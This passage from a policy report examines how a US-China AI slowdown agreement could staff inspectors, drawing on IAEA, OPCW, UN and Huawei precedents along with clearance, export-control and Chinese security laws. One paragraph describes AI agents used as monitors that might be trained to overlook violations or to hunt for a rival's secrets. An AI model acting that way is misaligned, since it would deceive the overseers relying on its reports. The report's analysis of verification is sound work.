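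The claim that theft would soon make the rivals equal is the weakest part of the argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up. American companies had therefore kept a lead despite years of leaks. Better access to chips may explain much of that lead, so the estimate does not show that their security worked. But it suggests that stealing secrets had not been enough to close the gap.

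The argument is also in tension with the case for inspections, because governments would not need inspectors if spies already saw everything. Harack and colleagues doubt that spying and hacking could give a state reliable, continuing knowledge of all the computations in a rival's data centres. Choussat and Khoja could answer that spying might be enough to steal a method, which can take only one good file, but not to confirm that a company is obeying the rules, which requires accounting for everything. That answer would make their position consistent, but they would have to concede that inspectors would see far more than spies do.

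A slowdown would make some leaks less harmful, because neither country could use a stolen method to train a forbidden model. But a company could still lose customers to a foreign competitor that copied its cheaper way of running models. If the agreement collapsed, each country would start the new race knowing the other's methods. The leading country would lose more from this, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

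Whole-lab inspection also depends on knowing where the laboratories are. Choussat and Khoja would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips each country declared, with satellite images and electricity use as a further check, which should reveal large secret projects. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. They are unsure about one equivalent to 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Harack and colleagues point out that even at a known company, managers could show inspectors one computer system while secretly running another.

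Choussat and Khoja are right that AI companies are bad at keeping secrets, but inspectors with this much access would still make the problem considerably worse. The plan makes most sense if both governments fear uncontrolled AI more than helping each other. In that case, they might openly accept substantial leaks to get an agreement.

### A treaty body controlled by two governments

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, have drafted a full treaty. It aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, until it can be done safely. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations by chips) and require approval for runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored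 building.

An Executive Council would supervise the treaty, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would decide by consensus and appoint a Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. The Director-General would run an international staff called the Coalition Technical Body, but either country could veto the body's decisions. The Council's members would pay the regular budget.

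The United States and China would do some of the most sensitive inspecting themselves. A run that needed approval could not start until inspectors representing both countries were at the site and had agreed in writing. Either side could refuse or demand changes. The two countries would also interview researchers, whose own governments could watch, and place auditors in organisations where forbidden research seemed most likely.

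Requiring an American and a Chinese signature for each run of 10²² operations could take a great many people. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s could complete such a run in 7.3 days. At the same efficiency, 10,000 would need about 17 minutes, so a large data centre could start dozens a day. The technical body could exempt safe kinds of work, but large sites would probably still need resident inspectors.

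IAEA inspectors report what they find, whereas the proposed AI inspectors could prevent work from starting. A Chinese inspector could hold up an American medical project by withholding a signature, without making a false accusation. The United States could take the dispute to the Council, but China has a veto there. The inspectors would need a deadline and a short list of permitted reasons for refusal.

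The vetoes would do even more harm in a challenge inspection, because the Council would have to approve it by consensus, so the accused power could block it. At the OPCW, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it. If the Council did approve an inspection, the host would have 24 hours to admit the team, and officials could meanwhile watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country could receive up to 20 such inspections a year.

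Under the draft treaty, both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors. The draft does not bar citizens of either country from the team, as the OPCW does. If the United States accused China, however, each could reject the other's citizens, so the inspectors would probably be third-country nationals from the technical body's list. The draft sets no limit on these rejections, so a host could keep rejecting people until it got a weak team.

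Foreign inspectors might get less access to military and intelligence sites, and machines might do more of the checking there. This is probably unavoidable, but a government that wanted to cheat would have good reason to do so at those sites.

Using third-country nationals would do little to prevent leaks under this treaty. The technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it received or produced, without filtering it. The body would be entitled to see all the code and data for a monitored training run, so a Brazilian employee's notes on an American company's code could reach the Chinese government. Other clauses require access controls and limit challenge inspectors to reporting relevant information. Negotiators would have to decide which rules take precedence, and that decision would matter more than the employees' nationality.

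The draft's fifteen articles contain no rules on how the technical body would recruit, vet or pay its staff, or on how many could come from each country. Scher and colleagues leave many details to later annexes, which is reasonable for an illustrative text, but governments have argued for years over these staffing rules in the past.

The draft would also protect company insiders who reported violations, and offer them and their families asylum. Insiders might notice things that inspectors never would. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough that governments could realistically make sure each of them knew how to report a violation. But an American engineer who took asylum in China would bring the company's secrets, so offering asylum in third countries would be safer.

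### How many chips people could check

For simpler inspections, a shortage of inspectors may be a bigger problem than secrecy. Harack and colleagues argue that a person walking through a data centre would learn little of value, but that people could not inspect every chip often. If an inspector could check 50 chips a day and worked 200 days a year, checking ten million chips once a year would take 1,000 inspectors. The IAEA has around 300, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the OPCW's number at about 100.

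Random checks would need far fewer people. If someone has tampered with 1% of the 100,000 chips in a data centre, inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one tampered chip. One person examining 50 chips a day would need six days. If only ten chips are affected, inspectors would have to examine about 26,000 for the same chance. Random checks are therefore good at catching the large-scale cheating that a big training run would require, but poor at catching a small research project.

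The calculation assumes that an inspector can recognise an altered chip. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to check the whole structure of an advanced chip after manufacture, at least without destroying it. Inspectors would mostly check serial numbers, cables and seals.

### Assessors who read code

Harack and colleagues propose that assessors judge code, data and models in a data centre that both rivals have checked and neither controls. The centre would preferably be in a neutral country, and nothing would enter or leave without both rivals' agreement. Each rival might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers there in an emergency.

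Software would examine the material first. If the result was unclear or one side challenged it, an assessor could look at the parts the inspected state had agreed to show. The assessor would report only whether the material complied. Harack and colleagues suggest that even a flag visible from outside the building might help transmit the verdict.

A yes-or-no verdict contains one bit, so 1,000 verdicts would send out 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of ordinary text. This makes it very hard for an assessor to smuggle out code through the verdicts. It also makes a finding harder to defend, because if an assessor reported that a Chinese company had broken the rules and China denied it, the assessor could not publish the reason for the finding.

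The bigger risk is what assessors remember after they leave. Harack and colleagues note that an assessor's memory, unlike a computer's, can't be wiped, and suggest banning former assessors from working for any government or major AI company for some years. In an extreme case, assessors might have to live in an isolated facility for years, though Harack and colleagues think this would rarely be workable. Assessors could do the most sensitive work early in their term and less sensitive work later, so that they remained useful while the restrictions lasted.

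Harack and colleagues cite as precedents the controlled rooms where Microsoft and the Chinese company Huawei let governments examine their source code. Those companies had a strong commercial reason to cooperate, since they wanted governments to trust their products. An AI company would gain no customers by showing its training methods to a competitor's government. Human assessors may also add little when reviewing a huge collection of training data, because they would depend on software to search it. They would be more useful in judging a short plan for how a company meant to use a model.

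### What machines could do instead

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) has American, Chinese and European authors. The paper draws lessons from past cooperation and distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. It treats the three as complementary, which suggests that people would keep some role even if the technology improved. It also acknowledges that some methods are less mature than others and that governments and companies would have to help test them.

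Whole-lab inspection clearly relies on oversight. The technical designs that Harack and colleagues describe seem closer to the other two approaches, and many of them use cryptographic commitments. To make a commitment, a company runs a training record through a formula that produces a short string of characters, and gives the string to the inspectors. The string does not reveal the record, but changing even one word of the record would produce a different string. Months later, inspectors can ask to see a few records and confirm that nobody has altered them.

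A company could still commit to a false record. Harack and colleagues therefore propose that the chips or network equipment produce the strings automatically while the work is running. The company could later send the real data to the neutral data centre, where software would confirm that it matched the strings and then check whether the work was allowed.

The neutral data centre could use confidential computing, a feature of some existing chips that hides data even from the computer's operator. Both sides would examine the checking software before it ran, and each would learn only the result. Zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, could in theory do something similar, but in 2025 Harack and colleagues considered them too slow for this scale.

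These systems would still need inspectors to confirm at installation that the equipment was genuine and to return after repairs. Harack and colleagues estimated that new network devices might take only several months to develop and deploy, while new features inside chips might take several years. They expected a full system to take a few years of serious effort. Choussat and Khoja see this delay as a reason to start with people. Sceptics of a slowdown argue that a state could defeat such systems by physically extracting the secret keys from its chips or using a laser to alter the data inside them. Choussat and Khoja reply that a slowdown does not have to wait for technology that can withstand these attacks.

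| Inspectors' task | Possible substitute | Work left for people | Who else must be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Sales records, seals and cameras | First inspection, repairs and random checks | Chipmakers' staff and the makers of the seals and cameras |
| Checking training records | Cryptographic commitments and reruns of part of the work | Checking the network equipment | Equipment designers and technicians at the neutral data centre |
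| Judging code, data and models | Automated tests using confidential computing | Unclear or disputed cases | Chip designers, the authors of the tests and the guards |
| Searching logs and messages | AI agents | Questioning staff and judging what the agents find | The agents' developers and whoever writes their instructions |

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification technology would let the two countries slow down without naively trusting each other. This is partly right. They would not have to rely on each other's promises, but they would still have to trust engineers, some of whom would probably be American or Chinese. In Iraq, American technicians reportedly hid antennas in the UN's video system, and a dishonest supplier could do the same to a network device in a data centre.

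Harack and colleagues suggest that engineers from rival countries could design verification equipment together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear inspections. They could also publish the designs and pay outsiders to find flaws. This should work better for simple devices than for advanced AI chips, whose makers guard their designs. It would also shift much of the argument about nationality from who inspects to who builds and repairs the equipment.

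AI agents could help most with preventing leaks. If an agent read a company's messages on a sealed computer, reported possible violations and was then erased, no person would need to see most of the messages. But a company might train its own agent to overlook some violations, and an agent from the rival country might look for secrets as well as violations. Each side could supply an agent, with both running under the same restrictions, but people would still have to settle disagreements between the agents.

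### Who would take the job

The people best able to inspect an AI laboratory already have jobs that pay much more than inspection does. According to figures that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give without a source, even the lowest-paid senior AI engineer earns almost four times as much as the best-paid inspector at an existing body.

An AI inspectorate could afford to pay more. Paying 200 specialists $1 million a year each would cost $200 million annually, roughly twice the OPCW's whole budget but a small sum for the United States and China. Finding 200 suitable people would be harder. That number is 4% of the 5,000 researchers Scher and colleagues count at leading companies, and an inspectorate limited to third-country nationals would have a much smaller pool.

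Restrictions on former inspectors would make recruitment harder still. An engineer who could earn $500,000 a year would lose $1.5 million during a three-year ban on working for AI companies. The inspectorate could pay compensation or recruit people near the end of their careers. Borrowing engineers from companies would be cheaper, but those engineers would read a competitor's code before returning to their employers.

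Andersson Sundén and colleagues base part of their case for a new international organisation, rather than an expanded role for the IAEA, on monitoring. In their treaty data, institutions used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate that states inspecting each other did. An AI organisation could therefore monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing continuously, and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

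The case for permanent staff is strongest for continuous monitoring, because someone has to maintain the equipment and remember what normal activity looks like. It is weaker for experts who read code. Andersson Sundén and colleagues complain that the OPCW's limit on service drives out experienced people, but they also expect AI to change so fast that inspection rules would need constant revision. An expert who stayed for decades would need regular technical work to keep up. They leave the question of how to staff the organisation professionally for later.

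### Leaving China out

Some American proposals avoid the problem of Chinese inspectors because they don't seek a shared inspectorate. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued that a coalition of democracies should secure a clear lead in AI and keep advanced chips from its adversaries.

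A coalition of this kind could still inspect its own members, and would probably find it easier to agree on staff. British, Japanese and Dutch inspectors would worry American officials less than Chinese inspectors would, although their countries also have companies that would like American secrets. Members could share some results of background checks, and they already have experience protecting each other's military information.

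Nobody would be inspecting China, so the coalition would have to rely on satellites, informants and hackers. These sources might be enough if the coalition only wanted to stay ahead, since it could watch for new Chinese models and count chips, but not if American companies had to stop a kind of research on condition that Chinese companies stopped too.

Scher and colleagues therefore regard China as essential to a halt. They would use export controls and other pressure mainly against countries that stayed outside the agreement. The United States could, however, easily test whether McGuire is right about Beijing by proposing a few mutual inspections of ordinary commercial data centres, where inspectors would count chips and see no code. Whether China agreed would provide some evidence.

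## What the United States and China require of people who see secrets

A single background check could not clear an engineer to inspect both American and Chinese AI laboratories. Each government clears people for secret work partly by establishing that they are loyal to it, and evidence of that loyalty would worry the other government.

### Why a clearance stops at the border

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information. Executive Order 12968, which President Bill Clinton issued in 1995, normally reserves American clearances for citizens whose record "affirmatively indicates loyalty to the United States". Investigators check police and financial records and interview people who know the applicant. Officials then weigh the results against the 13 SEAD-4 guidelines, which cover matters such as allegiance, foreign influence, debt and drug use.

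Some of these guidelines would suit any inspectorate. A gambler with large debts is vulnerable to bribery by Washington, Beijing or a company. The guidelines on foreign ties would be much harder for a multinational inspectorate to adopt. An American who spent five years working with Chinese inspectors and befriended some of them might have to explain those friendships when next applying for a clearance.

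The order makes an exception for foreigners with special expertise. An agency may give them limited access, but only to information that the United States would release to their own government, and only if investigators can examine the previous ten years of their lives. A Chinese engineer would almost certainly meet neither condition. The ten-year rule would also be a problem for many third-country nationals, because American investigators can make enquiries much more easily in Sweden than in most other countries.

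China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, requires employers to review anyone who will handle state secrets. They must have good "political" qualities and good conduct, and must sign a secrecy pledge. The law places secrecy work under the Communist Party's leadership, so in practice political quality includes loyalty to the Party. Companies that take on classified work must staff it with Chinese citizens.

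Governments that trust each other's investigators can accept each other's clearances, as NATO members do. The United States and China have no such arrangement. One would be of little use for choosing inspectors, because a Chinese clearance would mainly show American officials that Beijing considered the inspector loyal to China.

Clearances would matter most at military and intelligence sites, because most of what an AI company keeps secret is not classified. Other laws would determine whether foreign inspectors could enter an ordinary laboratory and what its staff could show them.

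### Which foreign inspectors the United States admits

The American law on IAEA inspections, which Congress passed in 2006, excludes only a few nationalities. Section 8162 of title 22 of the U.S. Code bars citizens of any country that the Secretary of State has designated as a sponsor of terrorism from entering the United States to carry out these inspections. The list of sponsors has included Iran since 1984 but has never included China.

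The same section requires government staff to accompany inspectors throughout any site visit under the Additional Protocol. The President must also have counter-intelligence and other assessments of those sites carried out at least every five years. Before adding a site to its declaration to the IAEA, the government must certify to Congress that every agency with a security interest in the site has examined it.

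The matching law for chemical inspections, which Congress passed in 1998, excludes no nationality. Under the U.S. Code, an FBI agent must accompany each OPCW team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. The President may object to individual inspectors, and must give great weight to a reasonable belief that they have taken part in terrorism, have committed a serious crime, or would endanger the country's security or "economic well-being". No court can review the objection. A similar rule for AI would let a President exclude an inspector simply because an American company feared that its methods would leak.

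The Senate had considered a much stricter rule in 1997. Senators negotiated 33 conditions for approving the Chemical Weapons Convention and agreed on 28, according to the Congressional Record (1997). One of the five they did not agree on would have required the United States to reject every inspector from countries that supported terrorism or had violated American non-proliferation law. The second category could well have included China, since Washington had penalised Chinese organisations over missile sales in 1991 and 1993.

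A senator who opposed this condition predicted that other countries would respond by "blackballing all American inspectors in advance". The United States would then lose one of its main reasons for joining, which was having Americans lead the search for violations, as they had in Iraq. In the same speech, printed in the Congressional Record, the senator quoted Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, an adviser to the President on intelligence, who had testified that inspections would produce information to compare with what the intelligence services already collected. China could reasonably cite that speech as evidence that Washington expected international inspectors to help its spies.

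The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 with 28 conditions (Clinton 1997, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*), so it evidently dropped the ban. The warning about retaliation would apply more strongly to an AI agreement, because an American law that excluded all Chinese inspectors would almost certainly lead China to exclude all Americans.

Nuclear weapons laboratories have tighter rules. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors* has barred citizens and agents of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from non-public areas that support nuclear weapons work since 15 April 2025. The ban covers Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, according to *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024), which was published before Congress passed it. Ambrose also reported that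 Senator Marco Rubio had wanted a similar ban at all 17 Energy Department laboratories. The department resisted his proposal. More than 8,000 Chinese and Russian citizens had access to the department's laboratories in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the AIP, an American physics organisation.

The ban exempts people taking part in IAEA inspections, but not AI inspectors. Livermore has one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, so an agreement that counted AI chips might well need to cover it. The Energy Secretary could waive the ban for a Chinese inspector, but would have to certify to Congress that the visit served national security and would reveal nothing classified. The certification must come at least 30 days before the visit, which would rule out a short-notice inspection.

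The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on international inspections of Department of Energy facilities* bars even exempt IAEA inspectors from weapons laboratories until the Energy Secretary certifies that they will see no Restricted Data, the legal category for information about nuclear weapon design.

| American rule | Whom it excludes | What it would mean for a Chinese inspector if applied to AI |
|---|---|---|
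| IAEA inspections | Citizens of designated sponsors of terrorism | Admitted with a constant escort |
| Chemical inspections | Individuals to whom the President objects | Admitted with an FBI agent unless the President objected |
| Nuclear weapons laboratories | Citizens and agents of four countries, including China | Excluded without a waiver |

Congress has changed its policy on visitors to U.S. nuclear laboratories before. An earlier ban on visitors from "sensitive" countries lasted from November 1999 to October 2000, according to the Arms Control Association's *Foreign Visits to U.S. Nuclear Labs to Resume* (2000). An AI agreement would be safer with its own exemption in law, because a scandal at one laboratory could otherwise lead Congress to shut out inspectors everywhere.

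### When showing something counts as exporting it

A Chinese inspector who lawfully entered an American laboratory might still be unable to look at much, because American export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. Under federal regulations (15 C.F.R. § 734.13), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and an engineer could make one simply by explaining controlled technology to a Chinese visitor.

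A company needs a licence to show information to a foreign visitor only if it would need one to send the same information to the visitor's home country, according to *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS, which runs the licensing system within the Commerce Department, does not apply this rule to permanent residents of the United States. A company can therefore show a Chinese citizen with a green card some information that it would need a licence to show a visiting Chinese inspector.

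How much the rule restricted an inspector would depend on the job. Counting chips would rarely be a problem, because seeing the outside of a server reveals little about how to make one. Asking detailed questions about an advanced chip's design would probably require a licence. Much AI software doesn't need one, but the government can extend its controls quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two new models, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

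Just Security argues that testing whether a model can help with weapons or computer attacks might release controlled information to whoever runs the test. If the model's answers counted as technical data about weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations would apply, and US policy under those rules is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens. A Chinese inspector might therefore be unable to watch the tests that mattered most to an agreement on dangerous AI.

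These rules would also affect some third-country nationals. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the arms regulations count every citizenship a person holds or has held, while the ordinary export rules count only the most recent. A Canadian inspector who was born a Chinese citizen would be treated as Canadian for most purposes, but as both Canadian and Chinese during a weapons test, when the arms regulations would apply.

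The Commerce Department has already solved much of this problem for the OPCW. Under the exception in eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, foreign inspectors need no separate licence to see equipment or hear explanations that reveal controlled technology about an inspection site. The exception requires strict protection of confidential business information and does not cover samples that inspectors collect in the United States. The IAEA's exception is narrower and covers only goods and software.

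An AI inspectorate would need the OPCW's version, because its inspectors would mostly handle knowledge. The Commerce Department could probably write this into its own regulations. The State Department, which administers the arms regulations, would have to make a separate exception, and Congress could object to either change.

American AI companies already employ many Chinese citizens, so they have some experience of limiting what a rival national can see. Of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024, 38% earned their first degree in China, according to figures in Just Security. Companies in other industries use technology control plans, which specify who may see what and how the company will record it. Just Security recommends that AI companies adopt these plans and vet people according to the harm they could do. Most staff would need only a simple check, while those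 able to copy a whole model would face a review of their travel, finances and foreign contacts.

Judging employees by their contacts instead of their passports is fairer, and probably more effective. But it would not help an inspector Beijing nominated, because that person would have the contacts the review is meant to find.

### What Chinese law demands of citizens and visitors

American officials who oppose Chinese inspectors would point to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. The law also requires those agencies to respect people's rights, and sets penalties for obstructing their work. American agencies can compel some companies to help with surveillance, but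 American law imposes no comparable duty on all citizens.

Scholars disagree about how much Article 7 matters. Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist on China's security services, wrote in 2017 that the law went beyond defending China from spies and obliged people to help with spying. Lawyers for the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei argued in 2018 that the law did not authorise the government to make the company put secret access points in its equipment. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, thinks foreigners read too much into Article 7 and that the state's power over companies does not depend on it. Donald Clarke, another American legal scholar, replied to Huawei's lawyers that the wording did not matter, because no Chinese court would protect a company that refused the government.

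Clarke's argument seems the most relevant to inspectors. Even without Article 7, an inspector from Shanghai would find it very hard to refuse the Ministry of State Security. Every Chinese inspector would not necessarily spy, since the ministry might not ask, or might value the agreement more than the secrets. But American officials could not tell which inspectors it had asked.

An American inspecting a Chinese laboratory would have a different legal problem, because China's definition of a state secret covers science, technology and the economy as well as defence, and officials can decide after the event that something was secret. Xue Feng, an American geologist, received an eight-year sentence in 2010 over the sale of a database on Chinese oil wells that officials had reportedly classified only afterwards. In 2023 China also widened its espionage law to cover any documents or data that bear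 on national security and interests.

An inspector who asked to see a laboratory's training records would come very close to breaking these laws, and would depend on immunity from prosecution. The United States could make a similar case against a Chinese inspector, because American law punishes stealing trade secrets for a foreign government with up to 15 years in prison.

### Permission to leave China

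China also controls whether its best AI engineers can travel abroad. In March 2026 the authorities reportedly stopped the chief executive of Manus, a Chinese AI company that Meta was acquiring, from leaving the country, according to CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a Japanese analysis of China's new travel rules. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI staff at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private companies now needed official approval to go abroad. Employers were asking some of them to hand over their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

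By late September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report that the Taiwanese news site Newtalk relayed in *怕都跑去美國？* (2026). These reports rely on unnamed sources, who did not describe a complete ban or say how officials chose whom to restrict.

China's regulation on exit and entry took effect on 15 September. Premier Li Qiang had signed it that summer, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Article 4 allows the authorities to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken the rules on exports or technology trade and may have endangered industrial or technological security, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026). The authorities can also bar citizens who break the law abroad from leaving again for six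 months to three years after they return, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

The Chinese lawyers 宋 and 管 (2026) point out in *841 号令深度解读* that the regulation does not require everyone to ask permission. The approvals for AI staff therefore seem to rest on separate, unpublished government instructions. Even the published terms are loose. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told The New Indian Express that officials could easily adjust what counted as a security offence, and that outsiders would learn how officials used this power only from actual cases.

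Under a new regulation, China may also refuse foreigners entry for one to five years if they give false information in a visa application or appear on certain sanctions lists (Zhou 2026, *China's new exit and entry regulation*). Unless the agreement exempts inspectors from this rule, China could keep an American inspector out by sanctioning them, without using any right of refusal in the agreement.

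The travel controls would make it almost impossible for an international body to recruit leading Chinese engineers independently. It could advertise a post and choose the best candidate, as UNMOVIC did, but the candidate could not take the job unless Beijing approved. The inspector would in effect be seconded by Beijing, whoever paid the salary. If the inspector's family also needed permission to travel, the government could keep them at home for as long as the inspector was abroad.

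China would probably say, with some justification, that this control prevents Chinese inspectors from defecting or selling secrets to Americans. It would also make it easier for China to demand private reports from them.

### American loyalty tests at the United Nations

Article 100 of the UN Charter is meant to free international staff from this kind of pressure. It sets the same rule of independence from governments as the IAEA's Statute. American and Soviet practice during the Cold War both conflicted with the article, but in different ways.

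In 1949 the UN's first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie of Norway, secretly agreed to let the US State Department comment on American candidates for UN jobs. By 1952 a Senate subcommittee and a federal grand jury were looking for Communists among the Americans already working there. Lie dismissed employees who refused to answer the investigators' questions and later let the FBI work inside UN headquarters.

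President Harry Truman formalized the screening in January 1953 with Executive Order 10422. The government would investigate Americans who worked for the UN or wanted to, and send its findings to the Secretary-General. That June, President Dwight Eisenhower added a board to judge whether there was reasonable doubt about a person's loyalty to the US government, even though Article 100 makes UN staff responsible only to the UN. The Secretary-General formally kept the final decision, but he made it knowing which Americans the UN's largest contributor distrusted.

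The board also investigated Ralph Bunche, the most senior American in the Secretariat, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for negotiating armistices between Israel and its neighbours. It cleared him in 1954.

The UN Administrative Tribunal ruled in favour of eleven of the dismissed employees in 1953. The United States objected to paying them compensation, but the International Court of Justice advised in 1954 that the General Assembly had no right to withhold it. Dag Hammarskjöld, Lie's successor, had already told the FBI to leave UN headquarters.

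American courts took much longer to act. In 1984 a federal appeals court ruled that the loyalty programme violated the free-speech rights of David Ozonoff, a doctor who had applied to work for the World Health Organization. Another court ruled against the programme in 1986, and the government stopped the screening.

These rulings would not necessarily prevent the United States from vetting American AI inspectors. Ozonoff wanted a job in public health, and the programme asked about his political associations. A court would probably be more willing to accept questions about debts and foreign payments for someone who would read a laboratory's code. The Chinese government would still have reason to object if Washington could stop an international body from hiring any American it considered disloyal, because all the American inspectors would then be people the US government approved of.

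### Soviet and Chinese officials in international posts

The Soviet Union chose which of its citizens could work at the UN, so it did not need loyalty boards. It normally lent them for fixed terms and made many of them hand over part of their UN salaries. A US Senate committee reported in 1985 that American intelligence believed about a quarter of the Soviet citizens in the Secretariat were intelligence officers. The estimate came from a rival government, but arrests and defections give it some support.

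In May 1978 the FBI arrested two Soviet employees of the UN, Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev, for trying to buy American naval secrets. UN staff at their level had immunity only for their official work, so a court could try them. It sentenced each to 50 years in prison, but within a year the United States had exchanged them for five Soviet dissidents.

The FBI arrested Gennadi Zakharov, a Soviet employee of the UN, in August 1986. A week later the KGB seized Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist in Moscow, and both men were home by early October. Limited immunity lets a host country prosecute a spy, but the spy's government can retaliate by arresting someone innocent. If the United States arrested a Chinese member of an AI inspectorate for spying, China might arrest an American inspector in response.

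Arkady Shevchenko, the highest-ranking Soviet citizen in the UN Secretariat, spied for the CIA for more than two years before he defected in 1978. Beijing would have to consider the same risk whenever it sent an engineer who knew China's AI secrets to live abroad.

Secondment could end the UN career of someone who broke with their government, as it did for Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet employee. He applied for asylum in the United States in 1983, with less than a year left in his UN term. His managers thought well of his work, but the UN did not renew his contract. He lost before the Administrative Tribunal, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice declined to overturn the ruling. An inspector who reported honestly against their government's wishes could end up in the same position.

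China used similar arrangements. In 1990 the Tribunal ruled in favour of three Chinese translators after finding that the UN had wrongly treated them as seconded staff and had given their government too much say over their future. The judgment suggests that contract rules can protect staff who are willing to sue and can safely stay abroad.

More recent disputes concern senior Chinese officials. Wu Hongbo, who led the UN's department for economic and social affairs from 2012 to 2017, later said on Chinese television that a Chinese official had to defend China's interests when its sovereignty and security were at stake. He described having Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist whom Beijing calls a terrorist, removed from a UN meeting. His remarks are hard to reconcile with Article 100, though he may have been trying to please viewers at home.

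Any Chinese inspector would know that Meng Hongwei's position as president of Interpol, the international police organisation, did not protect him at home. Chinese authorities detained him in 2018 while he was visiting China. Interpol soon received his resignation, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison for bribery. The charges may have been true, however, and Meng was also a deputy minister in the Chinese government.

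Chinese officials could reply that the United States has also used international staff, most clearly when UNSCOM employed experts on loan from governments. But China has more ways to influence its own citizens, especially now that it controls its AI engineers' travel.

### British-cleared staff and Chinese equipment

The Chinese company Huawei supplied much of the equipment in British telephone networks, and British officials feared that China might use it to spy on the networks or disrupt them. In 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, England, where staff whom Britain trusted examined the company's secrets, searching its software and hardware for weaknesses.

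The staff were Huawei employees who held Developed Vetting, the British government's highest regular level of clearance. Britain was the only state that had vetted them, and it could prosecute them if they betrayed its secrets. Huawei could hold them to their employment contracts and keep its source code on premises it paid for.

In 2013 a British parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself, because its own employees staffed the centre that checked its equipment for security risks. The committee wanted staff from GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, to do the work. A government review kept the Huawei employees but gave GCHQ a leading role in choosing the senior ones. From 2014 a board chaired by a GCHQ official supervised the centre, and outside auditors checked each year whether it was independent enough of Huawei's headquarters.

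The employees were willing to criticise the company that paid them. In its 2019 report, the board described serious defects in Huawei's software engineering and said it could offer only limited assurance about the risks to British networks. Britain's cyber security agency did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. So, as far as outsiders can tell, the centre avoided both a false clearance and a false accusation.

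Staff at the British centre that evaluated Huawei's products often could not confirm that the source code they had read matched the code in British networks, because Huawei's methods of turning source code into a working product were so inconsistent. AI inspectors could face the same problem, and a security clearance would not solve it.

Huawei took most of the risk of leaks. People with close ties to British intelligence were looking for flaws in its products, and GCHQ could have exploited those flaws elsewhere before Huawei fixed them. The company had good reason to worry, because newspapers reported in 2014 that the US National Security Agency had broken into its servers. No public evidence shows that the centre's staff misused what they learned.

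In July 2020 Britain decided to remove Huawei from its new 5G mobile networks by the end of 2027. It did so mainly because new American sanctions would force Huawei to use different chips, and British officials doubted they could assess the resulting equipment.

China has obtained similar access to American software. Microsoft agreed in 2003 to let Chinese government specialists examine Windows source code, and opened a centre for such reviews in Beijing in 2016. In both countries, a government worried about foreign software could have people it trusted examine it. AI companies would have to accept such people without the prospect of sales that presumably persuaded Huawei and Microsoft.

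## A staffing plan that both could accept, worked through

No earlier inspectorate faced quite the same problem as one for American and Chinese AI, but each dealt with part of it.

| Case | Who employed the inspectors | Who could refuse them, and on what grounds | Nationality rule | Protection of secrets | How it came under strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | The agency | Any inspected state, for any reason | None, but states may refuse people by nationality | Duty of confidentiality; some documents stay on site | Iran removed experts, then suspended cooperation |
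| OPCW | The organisation | Any member, for any reason, but not after notice of a visit | Challenge teams exclude citizens of the accuser and the accused | Managed access and secrecy agreements | Hacking, leaked dissents, unpaid dues |
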